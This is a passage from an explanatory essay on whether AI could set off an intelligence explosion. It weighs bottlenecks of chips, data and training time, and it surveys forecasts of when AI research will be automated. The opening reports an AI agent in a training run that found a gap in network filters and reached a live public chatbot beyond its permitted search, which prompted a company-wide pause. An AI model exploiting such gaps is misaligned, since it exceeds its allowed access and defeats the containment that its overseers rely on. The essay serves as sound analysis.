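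The September pause was broader. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until October 1.

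The pauses are good evidence that people at a leading company can still interrupt the loop, at some commercial cost, and that the models stop when they do, as a non-autonomous loop should. The pauses are weaker evidence about a much faster loop, because both were short and followed a visible failure. OpenAI's safety argument had also assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet, and the company learned of the gap only because the agent used it.

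OpenAI has since moved towards formalising the decision to continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Training would then stop unless people had a reason to continue it.

The faster research moves, the more progress a company would lose by pausing. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company that paused for two weeks would lose as much progress as it now makes in twenty, and a rival that kept going could gain that much of a lead. Companies would find it hardest to pause during an explosion, which is a reason to agree on the rules beforehand.

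## Could computing power, data or training time stop it?

Even a company that never paused its research would need chips, data and time to train each model. Neither people nor AI can produce these by thinking harder, so a shortage of any of them could hold back millions of AIs doing research.

### Why research needs chips

Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a change to a neural network will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Each test uses computing power. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas.

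Researchers with more time to think can make up for some of this by choosing their experiments better, making them smaller, stopping the bad ones early and speeding up the code. *Compute-labour substitutability*, written σ_c, measures how far more research labour makes up for a lack of computing power. As with σ_t, a value below 1 means that the scarce input, here a fixed stock of chips, caps the pace of progress, while a value of 1 or above means there is no cap.

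Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling with a standard formula from economics. If labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows *L*-fold while the chips stay the same, the pace of software progress is multiplied by

(½ + ½ L^((σ_c − 1)/σ_c))^(σ_c/(σ_c − 1)).

For σ_c below 1, this can never exceed 2^(σ_c/(1 − σ_c)). At σ_c = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L*.

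| σ_c | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the pace | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

Economists' estimates of how well workers can substitute for equipment in other parts of the economy imply a ceiling of between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI has used one such estimate, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion could end early.

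Forethought's Tom Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to equipment typically changes by about a factor of two, while an explosion could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not more intelligent ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times. Davidson thinks the ceiling on the speed-up is probably above 30 times, which would put σ_c between about 0.83 and 1. The table shows that the exact value within this range makes little difference until AI labour is abundant, when it makes a large one.

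In 2025, Davidson gave only a 10–40% chance that software progress would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips.

### Whitfill and Wu's condition

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added computing power to the growth equation. As before, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With AI doing the research on a fixed stock of chips, explosive growth requires the following:

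| σ_c | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, which is the familiar r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is computing power's share of research effort |
| Below 1 | β < 0, which means that ideas get easier to find |

The middle condition is already demanding. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, r has to be above 3.

The last condition is close to impossible. When σ_c is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a limit, and growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu therefore consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if σ_c is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

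They estimated σ_c from purchases by DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). A company that minimises its research costs will use more of whatever gets cheaper, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, computing power per researcher should rise by σ_c per cent.

The estimate was 2.58, far above 1. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of *near-frontier experiments* it could support, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

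The two answers differ because they use different prices. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing rather than staff. A unit of computing power got much cheaper compared with wages, which suggests that companies were readily replacing staff with chips. But the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive compared with wages. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something while its price rises, they probably can't do without it.

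Neither estimate is very reliable. The first uses better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divided their computing power, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run had never changed, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had only 27 data points.

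### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

If small experiments are enough, better software relieves the shortage of chips, because each doubling of efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But if an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, efficiency doesn't relieve the shortage, because it makes both the experiments and the largest run more powerful.

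Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a very large model, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might get better at it.

Davidson has a good argument against the strict view. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of those experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but they didn't. However, some algorithms may work well only in large runs, so the growth of the largest runs may have kept progress from slowing.

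*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A new network design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If researchers discover the design and then scale up their training, they will credit it with a large gain that they would not have seen with a fixed stock of chips. Past estimates of r, the returns to research effort, would then be too high.

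The size of the overestimate depends on how much training compute grew between measurements. In another invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and calculates that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. At the previous year's scale, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient. That would lower r by about a quarter. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the error small. Many public estimates of software progress could be further off because they compare models several years apart. Davidson had earlier suggested, in September 2026, that the effect might halve r and could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. Companies could largely settle how large the error is by publishing how well their new algorithms work at the previous year's scale.

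### Where Anthropic's gains came from

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company's recent gains in capability had come mainly from better algorithms. Until then, outsiders could reasonably assume that leading models needed ever larger training runs. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this includes post-training, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

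For comparison, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so the gap between the two figures is about a year and a half of growth at that rate.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in one run. If so, neither the largest runs nor the experiments that prepare for them have to keep growing, which favours the optimistic side of the argument.

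Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic found its better algorithms while it could keep adding chips, so its success with modest training runs doesn't show that it could have found them with a fixed number of chips.

Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled by October 2026. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that training compute didn't grow any faster during that time, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. But this evidence is limited in the same way, because a twofold gain can't show whether the ceiling is 6 or 100 times the old pace.

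Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI helped researchers produce more ideas, the company had a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In Kwa's conversion, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Allowing for this effect of compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, whereas METR's guess is about 80%.

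This matters for anyone who wants to slow an explosion by restricting chips. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ calculations in training as a threshold for regulating a model, and 机器之心 notes that many of Anthropic's leading models fall below it. Limiting the size of each training run might do little if companies can keep improving models without larger runs. Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting the computing power that companies use for research, which would apply even if each experiment were small.

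### Data that people have to supply

Leading models also need text written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and model designs to measure the gains from better data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The models used at most a ten-millionth of the computing power that Kaplan mentions, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

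In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome the data shortage by training models on the models' own successful attempts, as in STaR. This works best where a computer can check an attempt quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a video game, which an AI can play potentially billions of times to learn what raises its score. Much of AI research is similar, because an agent can change some training code, train a small model and measure the result. An AI working on a new drug, however, may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and those results are more expensive and harder to interpret.

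So data limits are less likely to stop AI from improving AI than to stop it from getting good at everything else. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether they could stop the loop too. The amount of data is probably not the problem, because better software partly means learning the same skills from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Two other problems are more serious.

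Data quality is one possible limit. Today companies improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building exercises from software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, people can't provide better examples for it to copy. AI would have to create those examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training the next model on the result. It could also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

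The other is that AI would make the human-written data it learned from obsolete. Current models understand the transformer design partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, the only writing about it would be AI's own, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of papers. So an AI that matched human researchers on the old methods could fall behind them on the methods it invented.

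Davidson, who also wrote this analysis, expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If every doubling takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the last. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the doublings would take 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months instead of 4, 3.2 and 2.5, and the whole series would take 29 months instead of 19.

This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In that example, if the resources needed to make good data rose by more than about 26% with each doubling of software, each doubling would take longer than the one before. Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, including that humans have written nothing about any new method when it arrives, but there is no data yet on whether the handicap stays constant. He would be surprised if the problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

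After an explosion, AI could still lack data about most other jobs. Davidson argues that the explosion would probably produce learning algorithms that need far fewer examples, and that such algorithms tend to work in new subjects even when the trained networks don't. AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience of a single job. Some companies might refuse to share such recordings, though, and recording more people wouldn't shorten a five-year medical trial.

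### Waiting for the next model to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation needed a run that long before it could help with the next, there could be at most four generations a year. In the example with r = 1.5, software doublings take less than three months from the third onwards, so training time would soon start to matter.

Some improvements don't require a new training run. Better code for running the existing model frees up chips straight away. Companies can also keep improving a model after pre-training, which takes much less time than starting again.

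Kaplan's figures suggest that such later improvements can be large. They include pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had almost exactly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly identical losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Most of these gains must have come from what the companies did after pre-training.

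However, Kaplan warns that intense reinforcement learning during post-training can magnify any flaw in how a company rewards its models, and that doing more of it on a weaker base model may be less safe than training a better one.

More efficient training could also shorten training runs. If software gets twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips. But whatever part of the gain it uses to shorten the run can't also make the model more capable. Suppose it splits the gain, so that each fourfold increase in efficiency halves the length of a run and doubles the effective computing power used to train the model. After a 64-fold increase, a three-month run would take about eleven days and use eight times as much effective computing power.

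In principle, training time needn't set a fixed limit. Forethought concluded in 2025 that such workarounds could allow a runaway loop even though training from scratch takes months. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody knows how far post-training and efficiency gains can go. A company might eventually be unable to make its model much better without another long training run.

### AI that helps to make chips

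Companies buy more chips every year, although assuming a fixed stock makes the mathematics easier. If σ_c is below 1, doubling the chips doubles the ceiling on research effort. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two kinds of feedback through which AI could also help increase the supply of chips.

In the first, AI designs better chips and better equipment for making them. Companies use the new chips to train and run better AI, which designs still better chips. This doesn't require more factories, but existing factories have to adopt the new technology and produce a large stock of chips, which takes many months. AI may also take longer to learn this work than to learn software research, because specialists pass on much of the knowledge without writing it down, and testing a design often requires physical experiments.

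In the second feedback loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. Building a chip factory takes years, and AI would have to automate everything from mining raw materials to operating the machines. Forethought expects this loop to come last, partly because robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

These kinds of feedback are slower than the one in software, but they may be more dependable. The returns to research effort on computer hardware have historically been about 5, far above the 1 needed for acceleration. Factory production can keep growing without new inventions if robots can build both factories and more robots, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could limit this growth, but so far new technology has more than made up for such shortages.

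Forethought's rough estimates reflect this. They leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to make new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | 10²³-fold |

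The gains in the last column are guesses about physical limits, and the estimate for software is especially uncertain. Even if software improved rapidly but ran short of computing power after only a thousandfold gain, progress could slow and then accelerate again once better or more plentiful chips arrived. Forethought considers this sequence fairly plausible.

Alternatively, better software and chip designs together might never be enough to accelerate AI progress. Progress could then begin at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speed up gradually as AI took over building factories. In both cases, people would have years of visible construction in which to notice what was happening, which they might not have if software alone were enough.

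## How long would it take after general AI arrives?

A forecast that an intelligence explosion will come in a particular year adds together three lengths of time:

- the *wait* for general AI, starting from now;
- the *handover*, from general AI to the point where AI does all of AI research;
- the *build-up*, from fully automated research to an explosion.

Someone who expects an explosion "soon after general AI" is talking only about the handover and the build-up. Forecasters often combine these with the time until general AI arrives, so two people whose forecasts of an explosion differ by ten years may disagree about when general AI will arrive, or about what the term means.

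### The handover could come before general AI

A general AI can by definition do AI research, so handing that research over to it would take time only if it was too expensive to run in large numbers, companies were slow to trust it, or people wanted to keep some of the work.

AI could also finish taking over AI research before general AI arrives. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. Most AI research happens on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and a company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own work. An AI might therefore do everything a research scientist does and still be poor at running a hospital. An intelligence explosion could even start first and produce general AI as one of its results.

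Forecasters disagree about how long AI would be able to do AI research before it could do everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would quickly use it to build AI that can do the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect slow progress usually reject this step, because they think other fields depend on things AI research can't provide, such as data that someone has to go out and collect. METR's evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic concerns only AI research, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. If these sceptics are right, AI could do all of AI research for years before anyone had a general AI.

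### The wait for general AI

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected general AI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

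His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November Legg put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that since 2001 he has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

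The two definitions imply very different handovers of AI research to AI. Most people can't do AI research, so an AI that barely met Legg's standard might not be able to either. An AI that passed Hassabis's test would probably be a better scientist than almost anyone alive, and companies would almost certainly have already put it, or a weaker AI, to work on AI research.

Small changes in wording matter even more in surveys. In 2023, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that does every task better should also be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the academics hadn't thought much about the question. The AI Futures Project draws a similar conclusion.

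### When AI could do the research

Chan and colleagues report that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations are based on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024.

At the faster rate, the horizon would double seven times between publication in September 2026 and mid-2028, 21 months later. That is a 128-fold increase, which would take a four-hour horizon to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. From the same starting point, the horizon would reach three months in early 2029 with the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used in his simulations, and in late 2030 with the old seven-month doubling time.

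If Chan and colleagues' date and Hassabis's forecast are both right, AI will be able to finish half of all three-month projects a few months to a year or so before general AI arrives. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will arrive at least six months before AI can do this. Even then, human researchers would still have to choose the projects and deal with the half that failed.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start instead from how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. The AI Futures Project, where all three work, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates as of August 2026:

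- AI made programmers twice as fast, which is 1 above the baseline.
- The amount above 1 doubled every five months.
- At a speed-up of 20, the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would take over coding around May 2028. Research would take longer, because it also requires *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

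By November, the same group expected the harder milestone to come sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so they expect little delay between automated research and general AI.

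The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Simple extrapolations from the new data put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to simulations that match this speedup, gives a median of February 2027.

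These methods are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on data from one company. If AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli believes, the figure would be below about 1.45 instead of 1.7, and the dates should be later.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its earlier model put superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. In December 2025, a new model pushed the date to about 2032. Roughly two years of that shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Less than a year later, AI was speeding up research much more than the new model had predicted.

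In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warned that a single setting in the AI Futures Model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and METR doubts that anyone can measure it well. METR made its own estimate of 2032 before it had evidence from inside Anthropic, so that date may now be too late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz takes a middle position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

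### From automated research to an explosion

Chan and colleagues' figure, a tenfold rise in the pace of software progress within about a year and a half of full automation, depends on *r* (the returns to research effort) staying at about 1.4 and on nothing else slowing progress. Software would double in quality about 8.5 times in that period, making it roughly 360 times better.

The calculation also assumes that once AI research is fully automated, progress starts at today's pace, with software doubling every four and a half months. That seems too slow, because millions of AI researchers would presumably get more done than the few thousand people they replaced. If full automation immediately tripled the pace, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about four and a half months instead of 17, according to the same equation. The size of that first jump can therefore matter as much as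 *r*.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combine uncertain estimates of the jump, of *r*, and of how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. They give about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Their result is less dramatic than Chan and colleagues' mainly because they allow for *r* being too low and for software reaching its limit.

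Davidson and Houlden convert better software into a larger number of AI workers, while the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model tracks how quickly AI's research taste improves. Tracking research taste instead makes a fast build-up less likely. In the median case of the December 2025 version, with no help from better coding or more chips, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in only 38% of simulations. In the model behind the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

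Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months and make research 32 times as fast. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the same gain takes almost four years.

More chips would shorten the time, and the AI Futures Model includes them. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 60% chance within three years, allowing for AI that helps design and make chips. Since August 2026, the model has also simulated the training run that each improvement needs before it takes effect, which made very fast build-ups less likely in its results.

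| Forecast | Starting point | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all research, at today's pace | *r* stays at 1.4 and nothing interferes | Ten times today's pace in about 1.5 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all research, after a jump in pace | *r* is uncertain and software has a limit | 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI does all coding | Research taste and the supply of chips set the pace | 60% chance of superintelligence within three years |

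The three results are compatible. Chan and colleagues show what happens if one favourable set of numbers holds, while the others give weight to many sets, including unfavourable ones. A newer toy model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, is closer to the first row. It gives about a year to superintelligence if software alone can keep progress accelerating.

### What other researchers expect

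People who build forecasting models of an intelligence explosion probably take the idea more seriously than most. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a wider group of 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the remaining five were at other companies or nonprofits.

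Seventeen interviewees described the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more autonomously, and eventually makes discoveries. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 of the interviews, people raised doubts that growth would be explosive, because of technical constraints. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

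Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route to automated research, while those at universities more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher attributed this to seeing objections fail year after year. More sceptical participants replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. Both explanations are believable. Academics also told Field and colleagues that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot, which would discourage research on the subject.

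The interviews by Field and colleagues are useful for showing where people disagree, mainly over what happens after AI becomes an autonomous developer, but the sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. The team invited 182 people, many of them chosen because they had worked on related topics, and interviewed the 14% who agreed. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from inside Anthropic existed.

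Expectations about when the handover will happen have changed quickly. METR's pilot study of forecasts, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, starts from the premise that AI may match people on difficult, months-long research projects "in under a decade" if recent trends hold. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation puts this less than two years away.

### Could it happen in days?

The equations allow years of progress in a matter of days, but only near the end of the build-up, not within days of a general AI being switched on, as some people imagine. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, which would mean nearly two years of progress in a week. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, it takes 17 months to reach ten times today's pace and less than two months more to reach a hundred times. People inside the company would see progress speed up for more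 than a year before those last few weeks.

By the same equation, research would reach the hundredfold pace within two weeks only if it became about 30 times as fast on the day AI takes over. Several estimates of how much a shortage of chips holds back research rule out a jump that large. Companies are also automating research gradually, so part of the jump will have happened before then. Anthropic has already doubled its research pace while people still do much of the work.

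New AI models also take time to train. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project suspects that real research has further delays that no simple model includes, so he sets a six-month minimum for a quarter of his simulated build-ups.

An explosion within days of *general AI* is easier to imagine. If companies automate AI research first, general AI could arrive when progress is already ten or fifty times as fast as today. The next big advance might then follow within a week, because the acceleration would have started a year earlier.

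### Could it take decades?

The opposite view is that AI will transform research, but over decades. For AI software, this requires weak returns. When *r* is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress keeps slowing down. But companies keep buying chips, and with fully automated research, more chips also mean more researchers. In the growth equation, software then settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of software = *r*/(1 − *r*) × growth rate of chips,

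where both are continuous (logarithmic) rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At *r* = 0.8, software would grow four times as fast on this scale, or about 39-fold a year. That is twice today's pace, if software now improves sixfold a year. At *r* = 0.5, it would grow only 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than today. The break-even point is an *r* of about 0.66.

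So if *r* is between 0.66 and 1, automated research would lead to lasting progress somewhat faster than today's, though much of this range would not produce an explosion. Progress would continue slowly for decades only if *r* was even lower, if companies added chips more slowly, or if some essential part of the research could not be automated. An *r* that low is possible, since the ranges of published estimates extend down to about 0.4, but their central values are higher. Halstead considers build-ups of more than five years quite unlikely once AI can also help to design and produce chips.

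Changes in the rest of the world could more plausibly take decades. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far more capable than people would need time to run physical experiments, set up supplies of special materials and comply with regulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts faster change, with AI producing a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In that forecast, progress is still fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive, as in drug development. So someone who expects AI research to explode in 2028 and someone who expects medicine to take until 2050 to change completely could both be right.

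### What slower research would change

Nearly all these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts describe what would happen if developers went as fast as technically possible. The actual dates should be later if companies keep pausing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

A pause before general AI arrives would delay everything after it by about the length of the pause, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the build-up that follows, and might even speed it up. Kokotajlo has suggested that if automated research arrives late, companies will already have accumulated vast numbers of chips, which could make the explosion extremely fast. A pause in training that let companies keep buying chips would have some of this effect.

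People have the most control over how long the handover lasts, because a company can keep humans in charge of choosing experiments for as long as it accepts slower progress.

During the build-up, recurring reviews would matter most. If a company in Chan and colleagues' example stopped all research for six weeks each time its software doubled, nine doublings would take about two and a half years instead of 17 months. The pauses would also limit progress to about three times today's pace.
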